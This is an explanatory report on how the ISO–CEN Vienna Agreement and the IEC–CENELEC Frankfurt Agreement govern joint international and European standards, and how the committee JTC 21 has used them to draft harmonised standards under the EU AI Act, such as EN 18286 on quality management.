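# The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements and whether they suit AI Act standardisation

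## What are the two agreements, and what must an AI Act standard do?

The Vienna Agreement is a cooperation agreement between the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). The Frankfurt Agreement is its equivalent for the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC). Both allow one text to become both an international and a European standard, so that a manufacturer can follow the same document in Japan and in France.

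The agreements matter for AI because of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but states most of them in broad terms. For example, a provider must run a risk management system and design for human oversight. European standards are meant to supply the technical detail. The EU needs standards that fit this law, including its aim of protecting fundamental rights. Companies that sell in many countries prefer a single standard for all of them, and an international committee does much of the technical work on AI standards, with no duty to make them fit EU law.

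A shared text has considerable commercial appeal. Thonet, Missiroli and colleagues (2023), who work for the IEC and for CEN and CENELEC, describe it as a way to use global standards to reach a European market of 600 million consumers. KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, gives a reason for caution in *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations*. It observes that many countries use standards to establish rules where they lack legislation. Such a standard may set a low threshold, and in Europe it could undercut existing rules. KAN therefore wants careful scrutiny of which international projects are suitable for adoption.

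### The four organisations and the two AI committees

IEC and CENELEC cover electrical and electronic technology, while ISO and CEN cover most other fields. Each organisation has one national member body per country. Germany's, for instance, is DIN in ISO and CEN, and DKE in IEC and CENELEC. All 34 of CENELEC's national committees also belong to the IEC, and CEN's members also belong to ISO. The American, Chinese and Japanese bodies vote in ISO and IEC but not in CEN or CENELEC. European countries therefore vote in both the international and the European organisations, but they decide without these other countries only in the European ones.

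An international standard and a European Standard also differ in force. The Frankfurt Agreement, published as Guide 13 (CENELEC, 2016), describes an IEC standard as a recommendation that no country has to implement. A European Standard obliges every member to implement it unchanged as a national standard and to withdraw conflicting national standards. Under the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), members also accept a "standstill" before publication, normally from the start of a project, during which they may do nothing that could prejudice the intended harmonisation. A vote for the same text thus commits a country to more in CENELEC than in the IEC, so a national body could reasonably vote yes in one and no in the other.

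AI does not belong neatly to either field, and the organisations handle it jointly at both levels. ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose AI subcommittee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). CEN and CENELEC established a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to the European Commission, its task is to draft AI standards, including those for the AI Act. Experts join through their national standards bodies, so the same person can work in both SC 42 and JTC 21. In a joint European committee, each country sends one common delegation and has one vote.

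### How a harmonised standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI makes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission starts the process by sending these bodies a formal standardisation request, which sets out which standards it wants, for which legal provisions and by when. A committee then drafts the text. The Commission does not take part in the drafting, but several EU officials have registered as "European Counsellors" in JTC 21 and attend its meetings to spot problems early.

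Consultants whom the Commission pays through a contractor, currently EY, also check each draft against the standardisation request and the law. This check is called the HAS (harmonised standards) assessment. CEN and ISO's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026), a set of training slides, places assessments at the committee draft and at the two European ballots, the enquiry and the formal vote. Thonet and colleagues stress that the consultants cannot veto the experts' consensus. The consultants' opinion still matters, because a harmonised standard that the Commission will not accept fails in its main purpose.

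After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission carries out its own substantive review. If it finds that the text accurately reflects the legal provisions, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. This citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a product that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers unless public authorities prove otherwise. An annex, which the standards bodies call Annex Z, maps the standard's clauses to provisions of the law, showing which legal requirements the presumption covers.

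Use of the standard remains voluntary. A provider can demonstrate compliance another way, but must then make the whole case itself. An international standard does not confer the presumption on its own. Even if every large AI company follows a text published by SC 42, that text has no such effect under the AI Act until it has become a European standard, made in response to the request, and the Commission has cited it.

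### What the AI Act requires of its standards

The Commission issued its standardisation request for AI, M/593, in May 2023 and later amended it with M/613. The request covers ten subjects, nearly all of which correspond to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of their providers.

| Subject of the request | Main provision of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Risk management systems | Article 9 |
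| Governance and quality of datasets | Article 10 |
| Record keeping through logging | Article 12 |
| Transparency and information for users | Article 13 |
| Human oversight | Article 14 |
| Accuracy | Article 15 |
| Robustness | Article 15 |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15 |
| Quality management systems, including post-market monitoring | Article 17 |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 |

Under Article 40 of the Act, which also provides for the presumption of conformity, participants in standardisation are to contribute to global cooperation and take into account existing international AI standards that are "consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests". This is weaker than a duty to adopt those standards, so a committee that studied an SC 42 standard, found it unsuited to the Act and wrote its own would arguably have complied.

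The European Commission takes much the same view. It says that European standardisation relies "preferably" on international standards, but that new standards will be needed where these do not align with the Act's legal requirements. Its example is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, whose goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. An international standard may therefore cover the right subject but serve the wrong purpose, since an organisation can manage AI well by its own objectives and still not do everything the law requires to protect other people.

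A harmonised standard is most useful to providers if the Commission cites it well before the high-risk duties apply, with time left to change their products. Those duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

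### Where the agreements came from and what they are for

ISO and CEN approved the Vienna Agreement on 27 June 1991 and codified it in a revised version in 2001. In April 2026 they issued a new edition of the guidelines for the agreement's daily use, which merged two older documents and clarified the handling of HAS assessments. The electrotechnical bodies, IEC and CENELEC, approved the Lugano Agreement in October 1991, replaced it with the Dresden Agreement in September 1996, and signed the Frankfurt Agreement on 14 October 2016.

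Both agreements aim to do the technical work once, and at the international level where possible. CEN and ISO say their members are committed to working primarily in ISO and to avoiding duplication of work and structures. The Frankfurt text contains the same commitment to the IEC. When CENELEC sees a need for a new standard, its policy is to find out first whether the IEC can take on the work. Thonet and colleagues trace this priority for international standards to World Trade Organization principles, and the hope is that common standards will lower technical barriers to trade.

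But this preference has always had conditions. CEN-CENELEC puts ISO first only where the resulting standards satisfy EU law and the needs of the European market, and where major players outside Europe apply them too. ISO recognises that CEN has particular needs, including harmonised standards, and either organisation may proceed separately if joint work does not produce the expected result. The Frankfurt Agreement lists the need to align a text with European regulation as an example of when CENELEC may make common modifications, which are European changes to the content of an IEC standard. The agreements had therefore combined international cooperation with a legal filter for decades before Article 40 did so.

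CENELEC's harmonised standards draw on international texts much more often than CEN's. At the end of March 2026, 28.5% of the harmonised standards that CEN had offered for citation were identical to ISO standards or based on them, according to CEN and ISO. For CENELEC, Thonet and colleagues put the share with an IEC origin at about 75% in 2023. The gap probably reflects the subject matter as much as the agreements, since electrical safety has a long international tradition. The figures show that an international origin does not prevent harmonisation, although purely European texts are more common at CEN.

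### Which agreement applies to SC 42 and JTC 21?

The CEN-CENELEC internal regulations list the Vienna Agreement for CEN and ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement and its predecessors for CENELEC and IEC. Neither agreement is an obvious fit for SC 42 and JTC 21, because SC 42 belongs to both ISO and IEC, and JTC 21 belongs to both CEN and CENELEC. The regulations list no third agreement for joint committees.

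The most direct answer is in CENELEC's *European Standards (EN IEC)*, a guidance page dated November 2018. It states that standards from JTC 1 fall under both agreements but are permanently exempt from parallel procedures, in which both sides vote on the same draft at the same time. The exemption matters most under Frankfurt, because IEC drafts otherwise go to a CENELEC vote automatically, whereas under Vienna the committees agree on parallel work project by project. CENELEC would therefore adopt a JTC 1 standard only after an ad hoc decision by its technical board.

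Thonet and colleagues repeated the exemption in October 2023 and noted that the remaining route was for CEN and CENELEC to adopt JTC 1 standards under "mode 5" of cooperation. In the internal regulations, mode 5 means joint work between CEN and CENELEC, in committees such as JTC 21. The term therefore describes who acts on the European side, but not which agreement governs the relationship with ISO and IEC.

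Later guidance gives JTC 21 more flexibility than the word "permanently" suggests. A CEN page dated October 2024 explains that the two European technical boards have delegated certain decisions to their joint committees. After consulting its members for eight weeks, a joint committee may now approve either the adoption of a published JTC 1 standard or a European project that runs in parallel with a new JTC 1 project. If Europe has already adopted a JTC 1 standard, a parallel procedure for its revision starts automatically, though the committee can ask the boards for an exemption. Parallel work with SC 42 is therefore possible, and the old exemption seems to survive only in that new projects do not enter the parallel procedure by default.

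CEN describes this procedure without naming either agreement, and none of the organisations' own documents cited here states a rule for which one applies. Either CEN or CENELEC takes formal responsibility for each joint committee project, and the ballots follow that organisation's rules. Vienna might therefore apply to projects under CEN and Frankfurt to projects under CENELEC. Two details weakly suggest that Vienna applies in practice. The notice that starts a parallel revision comes from ISO's central secretariat, and the European Commission gives Vienna as its example when it explains how European standards can adopt international ones.

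The two agreements are best read as covering JTC 1 standards in principle, with a special procedure for joint committees governing what happens in practice. The Vienna Agreement allows projects in which CEN drafts the text and ISO votes on it, but the procedure for joint committees provides only for European projects that accompany work in JTC 1. The published rules therefore leave unclear whether JTC 21 could draft a text on behalf of both sides with the AI Act in mind from the start.

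## How does one text become both an international and a European standard?

The Vienna Agreement is a more likely model for AI standards than the Frankfurt Agreement, and its procedure is more elaborate. Under it, CEN and ISO have four modes of cooperation: correspondence, representation in meetings, adoption and parallel development. Only the last two produce a common text.

### The four modes of the Vienna Agreement

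Committees that have no joint project can cooperate by correspondence. Each decides which drafts and reports to share, and any comments it sends must express its agreed view. CEN also accepts comments on its drafts from ISO members outside Europe. The CEN committee's secretary circulates these comments and reports back on how the committee handled them. The American standards body, which has no vote in CEN, can therefore object to a purely European draft and expect an answer.

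A committee can also send up to four representatives to the other side's meetings. They attend as observers, speak for their committee, and may contribute on the agenda items that concern them. When ISO sends representatives to CEN, it prefers delegates from countries outside CEN, which have no seat of their own.

Adoption means taking over a standard that the other organisation has already published. If CEN wants to adopt an ISO standard, its committee votes on a new project and then holds an enquiry, the first of the two European ballots. If the enquiry approves the standard, CEN skips the second ballot, the formal vote. This saves time, but the Europeans are voting on a finished text. If they want changes, CEN and ISO recommend that the two committees revise the standard together. CEN may adopt a modified version only if a joint revision is impossible, and it must then explain the changes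 and use a different reference number. Modified ISO standards make up only 0.17% of CEN's portfolio, while identical ones make up 35%.

ISO can adopt CEN standards in the same way, with one ballot and minimal changes to the text, but it seldom does. In 2025 it adopted nine, while it published 375 standards jointly with CEN. CEN also adopts ISO standards less often than it develops standards in parallel with ISO. It published 476 standards under the Vienna Agreement that year and counted 62 adoptions from ISO. Most shared texts therefore come from parallel development, in which one organisation drafts and both vote.

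### Who leads a parallel project?

A parallel project starts with a decision by each committee. Both organisations must have an active project of their own, so an ISO draft does not become a joint one just because European experts helped to write it. The committees also agree which organisation will lead, and that organisation's committee drafts the text.

ISO leads the drafting by default. CEN can lead only if it justifies the request and wins a simple majority of the ISO committee's participating members from countries outside CEN. Participating members are the national bodies that have signed up to work and vote on the committee.

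For example, an ISO committee might have 30 participating members, 12 of which belong to CEN. If the other 18 all vote, CEN needs the support of 10 of them to take the lead. A tie of nine to nine leaves the lead with ISO, and the 12 CEN members cannot break it. If the committees cannot settle a dispute over the lead, they turn to the technical boards of ISO and CEN.

Even when CEN has accepted a standardisation request from the Commission, with a deadline and detailed legal requirements, ISO still drafts the text unless enough non-European members agree otherwise. CEN remains responsible for making the standard comply with EU law, even if an ISO committee writes it.

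The lead committee works under its own organisation's rules and handles comments from both sides. The other committee receives early drafts, can comment on them and can send representatives. If CEN leads, it commits to respond adequately to comments from ISO members outside Europe. A European lead may not last, because ISO also leads revisions and amendments by default. Tomlin (2017) lists this rule in training slides for people who draft standards.

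### From draft to publication

Before the text leaves the committee, ISO can circulate an optional committee draft for comment. The lead committee then submits the text to ISO's central secretariat for the first pair of ballots. ISO members vote on it as a draft international standard (DIS), and CEN members vote on the same text in the CEN enquiry. Before voting opens, translation into French and German takes eight weeks, or six under a shorter period that seems to have applied since October 2026. Members then have 12 weeks to vote.

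After the ballots, the lead committee works through the comments, and the two committees agree on how to proceed. If the text has enough support, they may skip the second pair of ballots and go straight to publication. Otherwise, ISO members vote on the final draft international standard (FDIS) while CEN members hold the formal vote, and both ballots last eight weeks. If all four ballots are held, voting and the first translation period alone take 26 to 28 weeks.

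ISO's central secretariat prepares the final text, and the project leader has two weeks to review it. ISO then publishes the international edition in English and French, DIN aligns the German version, and CEN publishes the European edition with its own foreword and annexes.

According to KAN, if only one of ISO and CEN approves the text, the two consult on whether joint work is still worthwhile. The organisation that approved it may publish the standard alone, and the other then has no identical counterpart. If both reject the text, it goes back to the committee that drafted it.

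### Where EU law enters the procedure

For a harmonised standard, the CEN committee must also supply Annex Z, which links the standard's clauses to the law, and deal with the HAS consultants' comments. Annex Z is part of the text in both pairs of ballots, so ISO members in Japan or Brazil vote on a document that contains an annex about EU law. Only the European edition includes the annex when the standard is published.

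The consultants first assess the text when ISO circulates a committee draft, or at the enquiry if ISO skips that step. The enquiry assessment runs alongside the ballots and does not affect their outcome, so members can approve a draft that the consultants have found deficient. The leaders of the two committees then decide how to respond to the criticism. They can skip the final ballots only if the assessment was positive.

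The order changes for the final ballots, which both organisations normally hold only after receiving the consultant's report on the text. If the consultant finds a "lack of compliance" with the law or the standardisation request, the ballots stop in both ISO and CEN. The leaders of the two committees and the project leader then have seven weeks to agree on what to do, and CEN and ISO list six options for them.

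| Option | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the draft and obtain a new assessment before the vote | Recommended | The final vote waits for the new assessment |
| Obtain the new assessment during or after the vote | Exceptional | Any revision of the draft requires a second vote |
| Proceed without a new assessment | Exceptional, for example if the first assessment was short and simple | The final vote takes place without further confirmation |
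| Remove the links to EU law | The CEN committee decides | The text can become a European standard, but not a harmonised one |
| Abandon the project | Both committees decide, followed by CEN's technical board | Neither organisation publishes the text |
| Decouple the project | Usually requires decisions by both committees | Each organisation continues alone under its own rules |

Under the recommended option, a finding of "lack of compliance" suspends the final ballots for up to 12 weeks. The committees can spend up to seven of those weeks agreeing on the changes, which would leave five to make them.

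Voting before the new assessment is faster only if the consultant then accepts the text. If the committees must revise the draft to meet a late objection, members have to vote again. For example, the consultant might find after the FDIS ballot that a test method does not cover a legal requirement. The committees would have to change the method, and members who had approved the old text would vote on the new one. Editorial corrections do not require another vote, and the committees can still make them after a positive assessment.

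By a rough calculation, revising first, which is the recommended option, takes up to 20 weeks, with up to 12 for the revision and eight for the vote. Voting first takes eight weeks if the new assessment is positive, but 28 if it is negative and the committees then need 12 weeks to revise the text and eight for a second vote. Revising first therefore makes sense unless the committees are confident that they have already resolved the consultant's objections.

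Either removing the links to EU law or decoupling the two projects resolves a conflict between the common text and the legal requirements. Removing the links keeps the international and European editions identical, but the European one then gives no presumption of conformity. Decoupling lets CEN write a text that fits the law and frees ISO from waiting for a European consultant, but manufacturers may end up with two different standards. Decoupling also usually needs the agreement of both committees, so CEN cannot count on leaving a joint project whenever it chooses.

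Working with ISO or IEC does not seem to slow drafting much. In a 2026 follow-up to a dialogue with the European Parliament's internal market committee, CEN and CENELEC reported that standards without HAS assessments take 2.7 years to draft if they are based on ISO or IEC texts and 2.6 years if the European bodies draft them alone. The comparison is loose because the two groups may cover different subjects, but it suggests that repeated legal assessments are more likely to cause delay than international cooperation.

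### How the Frankfurt Agreement differs

Under the Frankfurt Agreement, the IEC and CENELEC normally vote in parallel. When the IEC starts work on a standard, the joint management centre of CEN and CENELEC registers a matching European project. The IEC's first ballot, on the committee draft for vote (CDV), is also CENELEC's enquiry, and the IEC's ballot on the final draft international standard (FDIS) is also CENELEC's formal vote. The parallel ballots open and close together. Under the text CENELEC published in 2016, neither its technical board nor a committee needs to approve this procedure in advance.

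The Frankfurt Agreement also differs in how it decides who drafts a standard. CENELEC's technical board offers new work to the IEC unless this would be incompatible with European stakeholders' needs. CENELEC can start drafting while the IEC considers the proposal, so it does not have to win a majority of non-European countries first. If the IEC accepts, Thonet and colleagues explain, CENELEC hands the work over. It reserves the right to finish the work itself if the IEC falls behind the agreed plan.

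European texts can still become international ones. CENELEC offers every standard it develops itself to the IEC after publication, and the two technical boards can agree that the IEC will vote on a European draft. If the IEC accepts a published European text without changes, CENELEC does not vote again and only corrects the number. Thonet and colleagues call this a "boomerang case". If the IEC changes the text, both organisations vote on the new version.

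Frankfurt also has explicit rules for split results. If the IEC approves a text and CENELEC rejects it, the IEC must still publish it. CENELEC can then exempt the standard, so that no European edition appears, or develop common modifications. If CENELEC approves the text and the IEC rejects it, CENELEC can drop it, publish it as a homegrown standard, start separate European work or submit a new proposal to the IEC.

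#### Common modifications and exemptions

IEC standards do not have to support EU legislation, but CENELEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Frankfurt Agreement* (2017) makes clear that they must not conflict with it if they are to become European standards. European experts should therefore raise legal needs while the IEC is still drafting. The HAS consultants also comment, but the IEC committee decides whether to act on what they say. If it does not, CENELEC can change the European edition through common modifications, which may add, alter or delete technical content.

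CENELEC publishes these modifications as a separate amendment to the European standard. The EU consultants or the Commission assess the amendment together with the standard, and CENELEC later offers the amendment to the IEC for possible inclusion in the international text. According to CENELEC, the modifications normally add stricter health and safety guarantees.

Under CENELEC's *Common modifications to IEC (draft) standards*, a European modification can advance alongside the IEC text if the European committee requests it before the IEC circulates its committee draft. If the request comes around the time of the ballot on the committee draft for vote (CDV), the modification may fall behind. A modification requested after that ballot closes needs approval as a new project and follows its own timetable. CENELEC can hold back the European edition until the modification is ready, but the European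 market then waits for a standard that the IEC may already have published.

CENELEC does not count the legal annex, which it calls Annex ZZ, as a common modification, because the annex leaves the technical content unchanged. The European committee must supply the annex two weeks before the CDV ballot starts. If the committee misses that date, the annex becomes a separate amendment and may be published after the standard.

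If modifications cannot make a standard compatible with EU law, CENELEC should exempt it from the parallel procedure, either temporarily or permanently. Usually this means that CENELEC does not vote on the IEC draft. In other cases, CENELEC does not vote but lets its members use the IEC standard directly, and they must then refrain from competing national work. Thonet and colleagues give databases as an example.

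The main practical difference between the Frankfurt and Vienna agreements is that CENELEC can keep an international text and use common modifications to correct the parts that do not suit European law. CEN can do something similar when it adopts a published ISO standard, but only as a last resort. In a parallel project under the Vienna Agreement, none of the six options after a negative assessment is a European amendment. The committees must change the shared text, proceed at their own risk, give up the legal link or end the joint project.

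The agreements also differ in which documents they cover. Under the Vienna Agreement, ISO and CEN can develop technical specifications and technical reports, which have a lower status than full standards, in parallel with a 12-week vote. The Frankfurt Agreement covers only standards. CENELEC's technical board decides case by case whether to adopt an IEC specification or report, and the relevant IEC committee decides whether to adopt a CENELEC one.

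#### How many CENELEC standards match the IEC's?

Alignment is high under the automatic procedure and has changed little over the years. The figures for 2017 come from Tomlin, those for 2023 from Thonet and colleagues, and those for 2025 from CENELEC.

| Year | Identical to an IEC text | Based on an IEC text, with changes | No IEC origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 72% | 6% | 22% |
| 2023 | More than 80%, together with modified texts | Included in the previous figure | Less than 20% |
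| End of 2025 | 75% | 6% | 19% |

Of the documents CENELEC published in 2025, 83% were identical to IEC texts. The 2025 figures include technical specifications and reports but exclude amendments, so they may not be exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

CENELEC's share of identical texts is about twice CEN's 35%. As with harmonised standards, the subject matter probably explains part of the gap. CENELEC's 6% share of modified texts is about 35 times CEN's 0.17%, which suggests that a standing procedure for European changes leads to more of them. Even so, CENELEC adopts more than nine in ten of its IEC-derived texts without changing their technical content.

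## How have the agreements been used for AI standards?

JTC 21 has adopted finished SC 42 standards, developed others in parallel with SC 42 and written some alone. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was working on 35, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's quality and standards portal, Portail Qualité. Although JTC 21 had all this international work to draw on, it wrote alone the first AI standard to gain legal effect under the Act and most of the drafts closest to the Act's requirements.

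### Which route did each standard take?

JTC 21 took the unusual step of publishing its internal dashboard, as it stood on 31 August 2024, in the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). JTC 21's stated policy was to base its projects on international work wherever possible, to limit divergence and save time. It wrote its own standards where it considered them necessary or more efficient.

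The table compares the position in August 2024 with the latest known status. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Route | Standard | August 2024 | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | ISO/IEC 22989, concepts and terminology | European edition published | Published; SC 42 approved an amendment on generative AI in late 2025 |
| Adoption | ISO/IEC 23053, framework for machine learning systems | European edition published | Published; SC 42 approved an amendment on generative AI in late 2025 |
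| Adoption | ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on risk management | European edition published | Published |
| Parallel development, ISO lead | ISO/IEC 24970, logging | In drafting | Final draft in June 2026; still unpublished in July |
| Parallel development, ISO lead | ISO/IEC 12792, transparency taxonomy | In drafting | International edition published in 2025 |
| Parallel development, ISO lead | ISO/IEC 23282, evaluation of language processing | In drafting | In development in July 2026 |
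| Homegrown | EN 18286, quality management | In drafting | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| Homegrown | prEN 18228, risk management | In drafting | In development in October 2026 |
| Homegrown | prEN 18229, trustworthiness | In drafting | In development in October 2026 |
| Homegrown | prEN 18282, cybersecurity | In drafting | In development in October 2026 |

The dashboard listed nine projects as parallel development without a question mark, and ISO led all nine. European experts can still do much of the writing. For example, Rania Wazir of the Austrian company leiwand.ai edited ISO/IEC 12792. But an editor in an ISO-led project needs the agreement of SC 42's members, including those with no stake in the AI Act.

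JTC 21 began work on a standard on "AI-enhanced nudging", the use of AI to steer people's choices, and had a fairly mature draft when it agreed to develop the standard with SC 42. The plan was to have one European editor and one from India. Joint development also required a new project proposal, to remove the European references. That was probably a small loss, because the standard fell outside the Commission's request. Removing such references from a standard meant to explain a provision of the AI Act would defeat much of its purpose.

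JTC 21 has also turned down joint work because of timing. SC 42 suggested developing a technical report on data governance in parallel, but JTC 21 considered its own text too far along. It rejected a joint report on sustainable AI for the same reason, though it expected SC 42 to reuse the content later. European work can therefore influence international standards without a formal joint project.

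A standard's subject does not always determine which route it takes. ISO/IEC 23282 covers methods for evaluating language processing systems, and prEN 18281 does the same for computer vision systems. Their scopes are almost identical in wording, but SC 42 leads the first and the second has a purely European number. Legal sensitivity is unlikely to explain that difference, so the availability of editors and the state of existing drafts may also matter.

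### Quality management: ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to control how it develops or uses AI. Under the standard, the organisation sets its objectives, assesses the risks and improves the system over time.

Article 17 of the AI Act is more specific. It requires providers of high-risk systems to have, among other things, a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for testing the system before and after development, and a process for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

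The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully align with the final AI Act, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* by Adam Leon Smith, who edits the European quality management standard. Some mismatch was to be expected, because SC 42 finished its standard before the EU adopted the Act. The Commission asked for a new standard focused on regulatory compliance.

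JTC 21 could in theory have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 with European changes, but CEN treats modified adoption as a last resort. JTC 21 instead chose to write a separate standard that would build on ISO/IEC 42001 and several other international texts. This left ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged for companies that already use it.

The result, EN 18286, specifies how organisations that provide AI systems should define, implement and maintain a quality management system for the purposes of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it applies to all sectors and belongs to a wider set of related standards. It was the first document under the Commission's request to reach the enquiry, which closed on 22 January 2026. iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal vote closing on 11 June, and the standard was published in July.

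The Commission then cited the standard in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, also records the publication that month of one harmonised standard, on quality management.

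Providers that follow EN 18286 can now rely on the presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers. The citation came more than 13 months before the first high-risk duties apply, which gives providers some time to adjust. The standard does not help them show that an individual system is accurate or secure enough, because other standards cover those requirements.

#### Why adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as well?

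JTC 21 also pursued adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 itself. By August 2024 the committee had approved the project over a Belgian objection, but it was unsure whether adoption was still needed and already expected that the Commission would not harmonise the standard. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the enquiry on adopting the text ran from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026.

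The adoption appears to have succeeded. In *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026*, the British standards body BSI now calls its edition "BS EN ISO/IEC 42001", where "EN" denotes a European Standard. A German version has also appeared, as Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* discusses.

Europe therefore has two standards on related subjects, and only EN 18286 carries the presumption of conformity. According to BSI, a company can combine them. If it already uses ISO/IEC 42001, it can use a mapping between the Act's obligations and its existing management system. If it does not, it can add EN 18286 to another quality management system or build its first one.

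Under this arrangement, a company that sells worldwide can keep one management system and add what the EU requires. This is less convenient than following a single standard but much better than following two unrelated ones. SC 42 also didn't have to rewrite an international standard around one jurisdiction's law.

### Why did JTC 21 refuse joint work on risk management and trustworthiness?

By September 2024, JTC 21 had declined to develop two central standards, on risk management and AI trustworthiness, with ISO and IEC. ETUC attributed this to "the specificities of the European context".

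Europe had already adopted ISO/IEC 23894, which offers organisations guidance on managing AI risks. Article 9 of the Act goes further by requiring providers to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. A company cannot decide what is acceptable based on its own appetite for risk, because the people who bear the risk, such as rejected job applicants, are often not its customers.

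JTC 21 had set up separate groups on terminology, on when a risk is acceptable and on how the new standard would fit with existing risk management frameworks. In a joint project under ISO lead, SC 42 would also have had to agree on the terminology and on when a risk is acceptable. Countries without comparable legislation would have had little reason to accept European answers, and each compromise might have weakened the standard's link to Article 9.

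After refusing joint development, JTC 21 could still use international work while keeping control over the wording of its own standards. Homegrown standards can refer to ISO and IEC texts, and ETUC described much of JTC 21's homegrown work as filling gaps between those texts and the Act.

#### Where are the two drafts now?

Control over the wording has not produced quick results. In December 2025 the risk management group was still finishing its review of more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft, ETUC reported. It was also clarifying which organisations the standard would apply to. To save time, the group had put aside contributions for a catalogue of risks and planned to return to them in 2026. It aimed to finish the draft in mid-December 2025, but the standard, prEN 18228, was still in development in October 2026.

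The trustworthiness project began as a single framework meant to address several subjects of the Commission's request. By December 2025, JTC 21 had split it into two parts. One covered logging, transparency and human oversight, with an enquiry planned for 23 January 2026. The other covered accuracy and robustness, with an enquiry planned for 11 February.

According to Portail Qualité, logging, transparency and human oversight each had its own part by July 2026. Its selection of major standards no longer included a part on accuracy and robustness, though this does not prove that JTC 21 had dropped the work. With separate parts, a dispute over human oversight need not delay the standard on logging.

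European drafting does not guarantee a good legal fit either. In late 2025, the Commission reviewed a working draft of the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, and listed the improvements needed before it could become a harmonised standard. The drafting team rewrote the draft comprehensively in response. But JTC 21 could order that rewrite itself, whereas under ISO lead it would have had to persuade SC 42.

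It is hard to say whether joint development would have been slower, because no joint version of these standards exists for comparison. The delays suggest that much of the difficulty lies in turning the Act's broad duties into requirements that companies can follow and assessors can check. JTC 21 would have faced that problem whichever route it took.

### How do the two logging standards fit together?

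Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help identify risks and monitor the system after sale. Two texts each cover part of this subject.

ISO/IEC 24970, which SC 42 leads and JTC 21 develops in parallel, describes common logging capabilities and requirements. It also provides an information model, a structured description of what a log contains. The homegrown prEN 18229-1 refers to the international work, places it in the context of the Act and supplies the Annex Z that links its clauses to Article 12. This account comes from *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), which calls the pair the clearest example of such a division in the AI Act programme. The dashboard also listed Smith as editor of the logging project.

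For software that ranks job applicants, the international standard might define how the system records the time of an event, the model version and the output. The European standard would then connect these records to the requirements of Article 12, such as being able to trace situations in which the system may have put someone's rights at risk. A developer in Japan could use the international standard without having to read the European one.

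Smith attributes this division to the Vienna Agreement, but the agreement does not require two documents. JTC 21 could have added an Annex Z to the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 and tried to make that edition the harmonised standard for logging. A negative HAS assessment could then have held up the international standard too. Placing the link to the AI Act in a separate standard keeps disputes over HAS assessments out of SC 42.

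In spring 2026, ISO/IEC 24970, whose enquiry had closed on 10 February, reached the final draft stage, and prEN 18229-1 reached the enquiry stage. Neither was final in June, and Portail Qualité still listed both as in development in July.

The international standard still needed final approval and publication, and it would not give a presumption of conformity on its own. The European draft was further from completion, since enquiry comments had to be resolved before it could be published and cited.

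The division also means that a late change to ISO/IEC 24970 could force a change to prEN 18229-1, if the European standard relies on the international one's definitions or requirements. JTC 21 has to plan for this, and the delivery calendar it presented in November 2025 included assumptions about when the supporting ISO and IEC standards would be ready.

### Did the October 2025 measures affect joint work?

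CEN and CENELEC were already well behind schedule when they intervened. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research, and the delay became one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the enquiry.

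If a draft passed the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish it. JTC 21 would then start work straight away on the next version, where it would deal with the remaining enquiry comments. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

This saves time at the risk of publishing standards with known weaknesses. It also means that fewer people draft the standards, although the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders. The Commission supported the measures and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. It confirmed that every requested standard would undergo a HAS assessment before its enquiry, which should reveal legal problems while the text is still easy to change.

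The measures have had limited visible success. EN 18286, the first standard to be finished, seems to have gone through a formal vote after all, so it did not benefit from the main shortcut. It was still the only standard published on 21 October 2026, ten weeks before the end of the target quarter.

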